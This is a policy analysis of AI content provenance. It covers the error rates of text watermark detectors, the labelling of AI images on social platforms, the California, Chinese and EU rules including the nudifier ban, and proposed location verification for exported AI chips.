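| Marked essays caught | 78 | 8 |
| Marked essays missed | 122 | 12 |
| Human essays flagged | 8 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91 percent | 44 percent |

When 20 percent of the essays are marked, a flag is fairly good evidence, though the school misses most of the marked essays. Wrong flags equal right ones when 2.5 percent are marked, and outnumber them when only 2 percent are. The results are only a little better with essays of 400 tokens. With 2 percent marked, the school would catch 11 or 12 of the marked essays and still flag about ten students who wrote their own.

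Each company also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot find Gemini's watermark. A school that wants to catch every chatbot has to run several detectors, and their mistakes add up. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of human essays, and their errors are independent, about 4.9 percent of human essays will get at least one flag. Among 980 human essays, that is about 48 false accusations, compared with about ten from a single detector. Once companies make their detectors work together, as the Code requires, such combined searches will become easier. Detectors will then need stricter thresholds to limit false accusations, so they will miss more watermarked texts.

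A detector this weak can still be useful to someone who doesn't need to judge individual texts. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a website's reviews carry Claude's watermark, and the detector flags 8.6 percent of them. If the researcher knows that it catches 39 percent of marked reviews and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, the true share is

$$\frac{0.086 - 0.01}{0.39 - 0.01} = 0.20$$

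The 20 percent estimate could be quite accurate for a large sample, even though the detector misses most of the marked reviews. But the researcher has to know the detector's two error rates for texts of that kind and length. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, no company had published figures on how its deployed detector was calibrated.

### Symbolic compliance

Two of the same researchers had earlier co-written a position paper, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025). It argues that watermarks might allow "symbolic compliance", in which companies meet the letter of such laws without achieving their purpose.

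Critics argue that a company gets good publicity for announcing a watermark whether or not it works well, while making the watermark strong and easy to check costs money and creates risks. An open detector could help people evade or forge the mark, while a closed one needs secure keys and a system for deciding who gets access. A company that marks its output may also lose customers to competitors that do not. If the law requires a "robust" watermark without defining the word, the cheapest response is to use a weak, secret mark and publicly express confidence in it.

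Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday complain that no law, standard or code of practice sets technical figures for watermarks. They do not expect legislators to write these figures themselves. The US Clean Air Act, for example, directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits for pollutants in the air.

They also ran a small test of how well watermarks survive routine edits, such as compressing an image or summarizing a text. They generated five samples in each of four media and made two edited versions of each sample.

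| Medium | Originals detected | Edited versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

Five samples are far too few to establish an error rate. The text result is especially uncertain because the originals that passed scored between 0.520 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52. The researchers also had to use publicly available models and watermarks instead of the companies' own products. Still, the contrast between text and audio on one side and images and video on the other is too large to be due to sampling chance. It suggests that a single term such as "robust" is inadequate for all four media, because a requirement that is easy to meet for images may be impossible to meet for text.

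Their remedy combines technical standards, independent tests and penalties. They point to how the US government handles encryption products. Accredited private laboratories test each product against a published standard, a government agency validates the results and lists the approved products, and the government can refuse to buy the others.

### How well the charge fits

The charge partly fits Anthropic. The company runs the detector, decides who may use it and has not disclosed its watermark's settings. But it has done more than announce a watermark. By early December, its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed many older models to which it had added text watermarks, although six of them may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers can apply to use the detector. Anthropic also warns on the page that a detected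 mark is not conclusive and that a missing one does not show that a person wrote the text. It would have had little reason to publish those warnings if it were interested only in appearances.

The Code acknowledges that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements, and it describes finding the best methods as an "evolving challenge". It therefore lets companies switch methods if they can prove that the new one works at least as well. Companies must test their watermarks before launch and regularly afterward, and authorities can demand the documentation and access to the detector. This flexibility is sensible, since any maximum error rate chosen in June 2026 might have been as arbitrary as the compute thresholds. The law firm Freshfields lists the 200-token threshold among the additions in the final version.

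The arrangement is weaker on accountability. A company that writes its own benchmark can choose one it will pass, and the public cannot see the result. Restricting the detector to experts protects people from misleading flags, but most readers then cannot use the watermark.

Delbianco and colleagues propose a way to make such claims testable without claiming that watermarks are unbreakable. Before launch, a company would produce a certificate stating how well its detector works for particular lengths, languages and kinds of text, and when it fails. Each time somebody checked a text, the detector would issue a signed report with a verdict that the evidence supports a watermark, does not support one, or is inconclusive.

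The detector would compare the disputed text with two collections, one of texts known to carry the mark and one of similar texts known not to. It would rule out "unmarked" if the text scores higher than at least 99 percent of the unmarked collection, and rule out "marked" if the text scores lower than at least 90 percent of the marked collection. It would give a definite answer only after ruling out exactly one of the two. The threshold for ruling out "unmarked" is deliberately stricter because accusing an innocent writer is usually worse than missing a marked text.

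In the researchers' simulation, the evidence supported a watermark in only 24 percent of lightly edited marked texts at 200 tokens and was inconclusive in about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it supported a watermark in 90 percent. The Code's 200-token threshold may therefore be reasonable for marking text, but it is too low for accusing people of using AI. The simulation also shows why the reference texts have to resemble the disputed one. When the researchers compared edited texts with unedited ones, the detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80 to almost 100 percent of marked texts, instead of the intended 10 percent.

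The simulation uses an artificial vocabulary and a single tournament round, so its percentages will not carry over to Claude or Gemini. The third verdict is still a good idea, and a practical one, since Google's public detector already has an "uncertain" result. The proposal is less satisfying in letting the company choose the acceptance criteria for its own certificate, because a regulator would be a better judge of how many false accusations are tolerable.

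### Whether the mandate came too early

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compared the main methods for watermarking text with the EU AI Act's four requirements and found that none met them all. Five months before the deadline, *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) noted that the Act did not say how to measure any of the four and that the standards meant to do so were unfinished. Google signed the Code but worried that adding rules while the technology was still changing could hurt Europe's competitiveness, according to Search Engine Journal.

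The qualifier "as far as this is technically feasible" partly addresses this objection, because the Act does not require companies to build a perfect watermark and its requirements become stricter as methods improve. But the qualifier also makes violations hard to prove, because a company with a weak watermark can claim that nothing better was feasible. Regulators could use an agreed benchmark to test that claim.

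Companies' record of voluntary action is the best argument for the mandate. In 2023, leading AI companies made commitments to the White House that mentioned watermarks, but the detailed terms covered audio and images rather than text. Google began watermarking Gemini's text the following year. OpenAI had built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it was withholding it because even a low error rate would produce many false flags across so many texts, and because it worried the burden would fall unevenly on people who write in a second language and rely more on AI for help. Both concerns were reasonable, but withholding the watermark meant the public could not test it.

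After the mandate, Anthropic introduced its watermark and cited the AI Act as the reason. OpenAI's list of marked formats did not include text in early September, but the company also deployed a text watermark during 2026, limited to the EU and to users who opt in. Either company is unlikely to have acted when it did without the law, especially given that OpenAI limited its mark largely to the EU.

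Companies could already mark text with little or no loss of quality, and the mandate produced systems that outsiders can begin to study, so the duty to mark text was not premature. However, the marks are not yet reliable enough to prove who wrote a short text, which the Code's drafters recognized when they let companies keep the detectors from the public. A school or employer that punished someone because of one flag would be relying on evidence that the Code describes as possibly misleading.

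The most useful correction would be to require companies that signed the Code to publish how often their detectors are wrong. They already have to measure this for texts of different lengths and kinds, and to document the results for the authorities, so the change would not require a better watermark. With the published figures, researchers could estimate how much marked text is in circulation, and an accused student could show how often the detector makes mistakes on essays as long as theirs.

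## Labels and detectors for AI-generated images and video

A watermark survives editing much better in an image than in text, but most people never run a detector to look for one. They rely on social media sites to label the images, which requires cooperation between the companies that make image generators and those that run the sites. Independent audits have found that the labels often fail to appear. Critics add that labels do little for many of the people whom fake images hurt. Defenders answer that outsiders could expose missing labels because labels are easy to check for.

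### One image, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses Google's Gemini to make a realistic picture of a flooded street, then posts it on Pinterest.

1. Google attaches content credentials to the file. These are signed metadata under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. They state that AI made the picture, and they include a hash, a short code that software calculates from the image data. Google signs the record with a secret key. If somebody later changes the picture, the hash no longer matches.
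2. Google also hides a watermark called SynthID in the pixels.
3. The user uploads the file. Many platforms strip metadata at this point to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and a screenshot loses it too.
4. Pinterest's software searches the file for metadata it can read.
5. If it finds any, Pinterest can show a label.

The signature makes credentials hard to forge, but anyone can delete them, and the file then looks like an ordinary photo. The watermark survives more handling, but finding it requires Google's detector. According to the European Broadcasting Union's news service, EBU Spotlight, Google has built that detector into Gemini, Chrome and its search engine, though the watermark can be hard to detect in heavily compressed or edited files.

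In March 2026, the online publication Indicator tested how well platforms label AI-generated content. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, used the results to work out where provenance information was lost. OpenAI and Google both attach C2PA credentials but use different versions of the standard. Meta uses a simpler metadata tag that IPTC designed.

| Image made with | Metadata | On LinkedIn | On Pinterest |
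|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA | Labeled | Labeled |
| Google | C2PA, a different version | Labeled | Missed |
| Meta | IPTC tag | Missed | Labeled |

Google's credentials worked on LinkedIn and Pinterest's software worked on OpenAI's images, but the flooded street would have appeared on Pinterest without a label. IPTC recommends that generators attach both kinds of metadata. This is sensible advice because adding a second tag takes very little work, though IPTC has an interest in promoting its own tag.

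A platform can also mislead people even when it reads a signal correctly. In 2024, Meta put the label "Made with AI" on real photographs that people had only retouched, using software that recorded the use of an AI feature. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

### Which generators mark their images

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 popular image generators more than a year before the EU's marking duty applied. They asked each system for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, they asked for a deepfake of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the saved files for metadata, known watermarks and visible labels, and read the companies' documentation.

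They found a machine-readable mark in 19 systems (38 percent) and a visible label in nine (18 percent). The next table shows their results by type of system.

| Type of system | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Connects to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |

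The journal version, *Missing the Mark* (2026), gives the same totals. The abstract of an earlier draft put visible labels at 8 percent, which happens to match the four systems whose labels users could not remove. The other five let users switch the label off or pay to remove it. Some small companies apparently used the label mainly to sell subscriptions.

The researchers describe the marking in 38 percent of systems as "adequate", which is generous. Five of these 19 systems marked only some of the test images, and another six relied on unsigned metadata. That leaves eight systems, or 16 percent, that apparently used signed credentials or an invisible watermark throughout. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could have missed watermarks that companies kept secret.

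Marks often disappeared when one company built on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermark with some of their models, but many apps running those models produced images without it. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore want model developers to build the watermark into the model. The developers of a small app would then have to remove the mark deliberately instead of remembering to add one.

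### Indicator's three audits

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Incompatible standards cannot fully explain this, because a company that runs both the generator and the platform does not have to wait for others to agree on a standard. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labeling would improve.

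For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent. The other four had improved since October. Whether a label appeared also depended on the device used for the upload, which an ordinary viewer could not know.

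The third audit examined detectors rather than labels. California and the EU had just begun to require companies to help the public identify their AI-generated content. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for detection tools from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own generator.

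A detector that misses its own company's images is a clear technical failure, but a company's lack of a detector is harder to interpret. Indicator wrote that the companies without detectors seemed to be breaking the law, but the EU had given systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. California has since changed its law to let companies rely on a suitable third-party tool.

### The laws in California and China

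California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) summarizes the original version, which applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. Companies had to hide a disclosure in each file, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, which is a serious sum for a start-up but trivial for Meta.

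Less than two months later, the state rewrote the law with SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers generators of any size that are publicly accessible in California. To the extent technically feasible, companies must still embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. They no longer have to offer a visible label. A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detector, and companies may limit access to it to prevent malicious use. The rules also exempt images that AI has only cropped, resized or otherwise slightly modified, which should help avoid mistakes like Meta's in 2024.

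In SB 1000's findings, the legislature concedes that "AI provenance technology is still developing", TechInformed reported. Critics of premature mandates could cite that sentence, and the quick rewrite of the law gives them some support. But legislators kept the hidden disclosure requirement, extended it to more companies, and mainly changed the rules around it. The episode therefore looks more like a drafting problem than proof that the technology was not ready.

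The law does not yet apply to platforms, where many of the failures occurred. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for this metadata and show users what it reveals. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, they also may not knowingly strip it, to the extent technically feasible. That duty covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA credentials and IPTC's tag both seem to qualify, so the new duties may well close the gaps at LinkedIn and Pinterest. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer similar disclosures.

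China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, put more weight on what the viewer sees. They also cover text. AI services must add metadata to their output and put a visible label on content that could mislead people, such as realistic faces and voices. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check each file and choose one of three labels:

| What the platform finds | Label |
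|---|---|
| Metadata showing that AI made the content | AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI content | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

Platforms can apply the third label even to a fake whose metadata somebody has deleted, a problem that California's law leaves open. But they then have to guess, and they will label some real photographs. The Chinese rules also let a user ask for content without a visible label, if the user accepts responsibility for labeling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. Such records could help the authorities find satirists as well as fraudsters. California's law, by contrast, generally prohibits the verification tool from revealing personal information found in a file.

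### How people read a label or its absence

Even perfect labels would help only if people drew the right conclusions from them. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with headlines in 2024, using nearly 5,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. AI labels therefore seem to act as a mild, general warning that makes people warier of honest uses of AI as well as of lies.

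A warning can also fail to undo the effect of a fake. In experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, participants watched a deepfake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, even if they had read and believed a warning that it was fake.

Critics worry most that labeling some images will make people trust the unlabeled ones more. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues call this the "implied truth effect". In one of their 2020 experiments, participants would consider sharing 30 percent of false news headlines when none had a warning. When most of the false headlines had one, the figure fell to 16 percent for those headlines but rose to 36 percent for the false headlines without a warning. Participants apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story. The experiment tested fact-checking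 labels on headlines, so the effect of AI labels on images may be larger or smaller.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 realistic images, 300 of them AI-generated, and the platform never labels a real photo by mistake. The table uses labeling rates from Indicator's second audit to show how much a missing label should reassure people.

| Share of AI images labeled | AI images without a label | All images without a label | Chance that an unlabeled image is AI-generated |
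|---|---|---|---|
| 14 percent (Instagram) | 257 | 957 | 27 percent |
| 33 percent (TikTok) | 200 | 900 | 22 percent |
| 67 percent (LinkedIn, Pinterest) | 99 | 799 | 12 percent |

Before looking for a label, a viewer should assume a 30 percent chance that a picture is AI-generated. On Instagram, a missing label lowers that chance only to 27 percent, so it is almost no evidence that the picture is real. Even on the best platforms, a viewer who assumes that every unlabeled picture is real will be wrong about one time in eight.

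Labels probably perform worse against deliberate deception. Indicator used well-known generators and uploaded the results without trying to hide their origin. A fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark, delete the metadata or take a screenshot. The audits are a valid test of the companies' promises, but because they only cover cooperative users, they are a poor measure of how well labels protect people from fraud.

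### Whom a label protects

A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), lists sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation as harms from fake content. Scams and disinformation usually work by deceiving the viewer, so a label that viewers notice and believe can reduce the damage. But a label does not help the person shown in a sexual deepfake. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that AI-generated nude images cause distress even when clearly labeled as fake. It adds that people who rely on watermarks may overlook real photos that someone has manipulated by other means.

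Supporters of the laws make fairly modest claims. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law, presents provenance data in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) as one more tool for voters and journalists, and his office accepts that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation. For example, a newspaper that receives a dramatic picture can check its credentials before printing it. For this purpose the system doesn't have to catch every fake, because a valid signature from a known camera or generator is useful evidence by itself.

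The defenders' best argument is that outsiders can hold platforms accountable for labeling by testing it themselves. Indicator could measure the platforms' performance by posting pictures known to be AI-generated and checking whether labels appeared. Unlike METR in its work on Anthropic's risk report, Indicator needed no access to internal records, and the companies could not redact the results. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell, told Indicator that researchers and regulators should run such audits regularly instead of assuming that a feature works once a company has launched it.

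The first two audits tested voluntary promises, because the legal duties in California and the EU had not yet taken effect. Defenders sometimes credit the law, but outsiders could identify these failures because the promises were specific enough to check. A law adds the power to penalize such failures. That power seems necessary, because the companies had promised labels by early 2024, and two years later Instagram was still failing to label six out of seven images.

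### Banning the tool instead of marking its output

The EU has taken a more direct approach to sexual deepfakes. The AI Act has prohibited "nudifiers" since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Legislators added the ban in the Digital Omnibus after users of X's chatbot, Grok, made thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the text. It bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the rule in either of two situations:

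- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. That percentage is more than twice the one that applies to failing to mark AI-generated content.

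The ban avoids the weaknesses of labeling when an app advertises that it can undress people. A regulator can tell from the advertising what the app is for, without relying on a detector that makes errors. The victim doesn't have to depend on a platform to read the metadata or on viewers to care that the picture is fake.

General image generators are a harder case because the ban still depends on technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A generator cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented. The safest design would refuse every nudification request involving a real person, including the few from people who want an image of themselves. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" is open to the same argument as "acceptable" risk in the rules for high-risk systems, and the developer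 will again be the first to interpret it.

Regulators can at least test these safeguards. A tester could make 300 varied attempts to undress photos of volunteers. Even if all 300 were refused, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could be as high as 1 percent. Whether such a safeguard can "reliably prevent" abuse is a legal question that testing cannot settle. Testing for child abuse material is harder because any attempt that got past the safeguard would produce illegal images, so testers need a defense under national law.

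The ban also has non-technical limits. It applies to deployers who use a system to make such images, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private, non-professional use. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo would therefore probably fall under criminal law instead. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

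## Location checks on exported AI chips

Advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and the United States uses this to limit China's computing power by requiring licenses to export the best ones. Smugglers get around the rules by buying chips in other countries and sending them on to China. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that exported chips have not ended up somewhere unauthorized. Critics call the technology unproven and expect it to drive away foreign buyers, while supporters answer that the current rules rely on paperwork.

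### How many chips smugglers divert

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, says that AI chips indisputably reach China and other unauthorized countries, but that nobody knows exactly how many. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

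Individual cases also suggest a large trade. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The charges are still allegations. At the Russian deal's price of about $37,500 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 67,000 chips, almost half the think tank's median estimate for all of 2024, though newer chips cost more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

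### Timing a chip's reply

The main proposal is to check a chip's location by timing how long it takes to answer a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic procedure.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
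3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server in kilometers is at most

$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t$$

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. So a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away.

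How much a reply proves also depends on the server's location. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometers from the nearest part of China, but Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the border.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in China? (server in Singapore) | Could the chip be in China? (server in Hanoi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | No | No |
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | No | Yes |
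| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No | Yes |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes | Yes |

An inspector can draw a circle around each of several servers, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city.

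The check would be fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. CSET describes a full system that includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and calls its cost "feasible but non-trivial".

### Silent chips and remote customers

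A chip can respond only when it is installed and connected to a network, so the check reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. An installed chip may also stop responding because it has failed or its owner has switched it off. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips abroad and smugglers divert 500 of them, which then stop responding. At the same fault rate, about 450 others will fail within a year, so only about half of the unresponsive chips will have been smuggled, and fewer than that if owners have switched some off. Investigators would learn more from when and where chips stop responding, since 500 chips at one address are unlikely to fail in the same week.

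A location check does not show who is using a chip, even if the chip's reply is prompt and correctly signed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Until recently, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a foreign data center without breaking US export rules, and those chips would have passed a location check.

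The Commerce Department addressed this separately with a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that an overseas data center now needs a US license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers already above that limit have until February 17, 2027. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who the data center's customers are and how much capacity each one rents. They can learn this from contracts, background checks and audits, but not from how quickly a chip responds to a location check.

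### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would not have to be part of the chip itself. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as possible methods. Commerce would decide which method to require, and one would be enough.

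In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares this text with the original and complains that the deadlines are now much too long.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
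| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the study |

If Congress passed the bill this month and Commerce used all the time allowed, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones.

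The bill's prospects improved after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March. The House committee approved it a week later (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Sen. Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, and congressional leaders could publish the text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though the final wording may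 differ from the committee's.

### What Nvidia has built

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff privately told him they could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about his account, but the company's products support it.

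Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and verify where they are. It now covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays. On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites.

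Nvidia has not announced a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for refusing. Voltgrid News notes that only Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on. No outsider has confirmed the company's figures or published how often the tool gets a location wrong. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the customers it is supposed to check. CSET recommends that a government-certified third party run the servers instead.

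Experts disagree about how soon a dependable system could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is realistic. CSET supports location checks with reservations, saying they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

### Security, trust and the choice of countries

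The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make the chips less secure. Any feature that lets an outside server communicate with a chip gives attackers another target. Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text explicitly forbids kill switches and geofences (which disable a chip outside a set area), but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* them. Foster also plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a verified license before it could connect. Buyers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks will lead to stricter controls.

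The surveillance worry is weaker for the timing check alone, because a reply contains no information about what the chip is computing. A full monitoring service like Fleet Intelligence collects more data. Foreign customers may not trust American assurances about either, particularly since US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). Reuel and colleagues warned about this kind of dual use. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors and cited American proposals for chip tracking. China has its own reasons to object, but the same doubts could spread to friendlier countries. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the measures would preserve global trust in US technology.

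Several objectors would lose money if they are right about foreign buyers. Nvidia and the other members of the trade association sell the chips, and Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier export bill. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules risk "vilifying an entire region". GeoComply, which sells location checks, could gain from the bill, and its paper with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, argues for it.

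The most basic objection is political, because a server can establish that a chip is in Malaysia but not whether Malaysians should be allowed to have it. The remote-access rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. Washington has also changed its policy on China and decided to allow sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that this helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. A location check based on the timing of a chip's reply would give the same result for a smuggled H200 in Shanghai as for one sold there under license.

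The displacement critique applies only weakly to the bill itself, because elected officials choose the permitted countries, though those officials do not answer to the foreign companies and universities that lose access. Nvidia's role is more troubling because it now asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates any chips. A private company may therefore be deciding who gets scarce computing power without having to explain its reasons.

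### Paperwork as the alternative

Supporters of location checks point to the government's limited ability to track exported chips now. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective and checks of export documents as less so, with low effectiveness. They also rate on-site inspections highly, but inspections are expensive and the bureau is short of staff. Inspectors can also be deceived, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

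The CAIS Action Fund argues that without location checks the bureau must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers toward Chinese chips, or approve more of them and accept large-scale smuggling. This answers the complaint about honest customers in Southeast Asia well, since they could use a check to prove they have kept their chips. Rudometkin himself said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. The argument works only if officials approve more exports in return, which the March text of the bill does not appear to guarantee.

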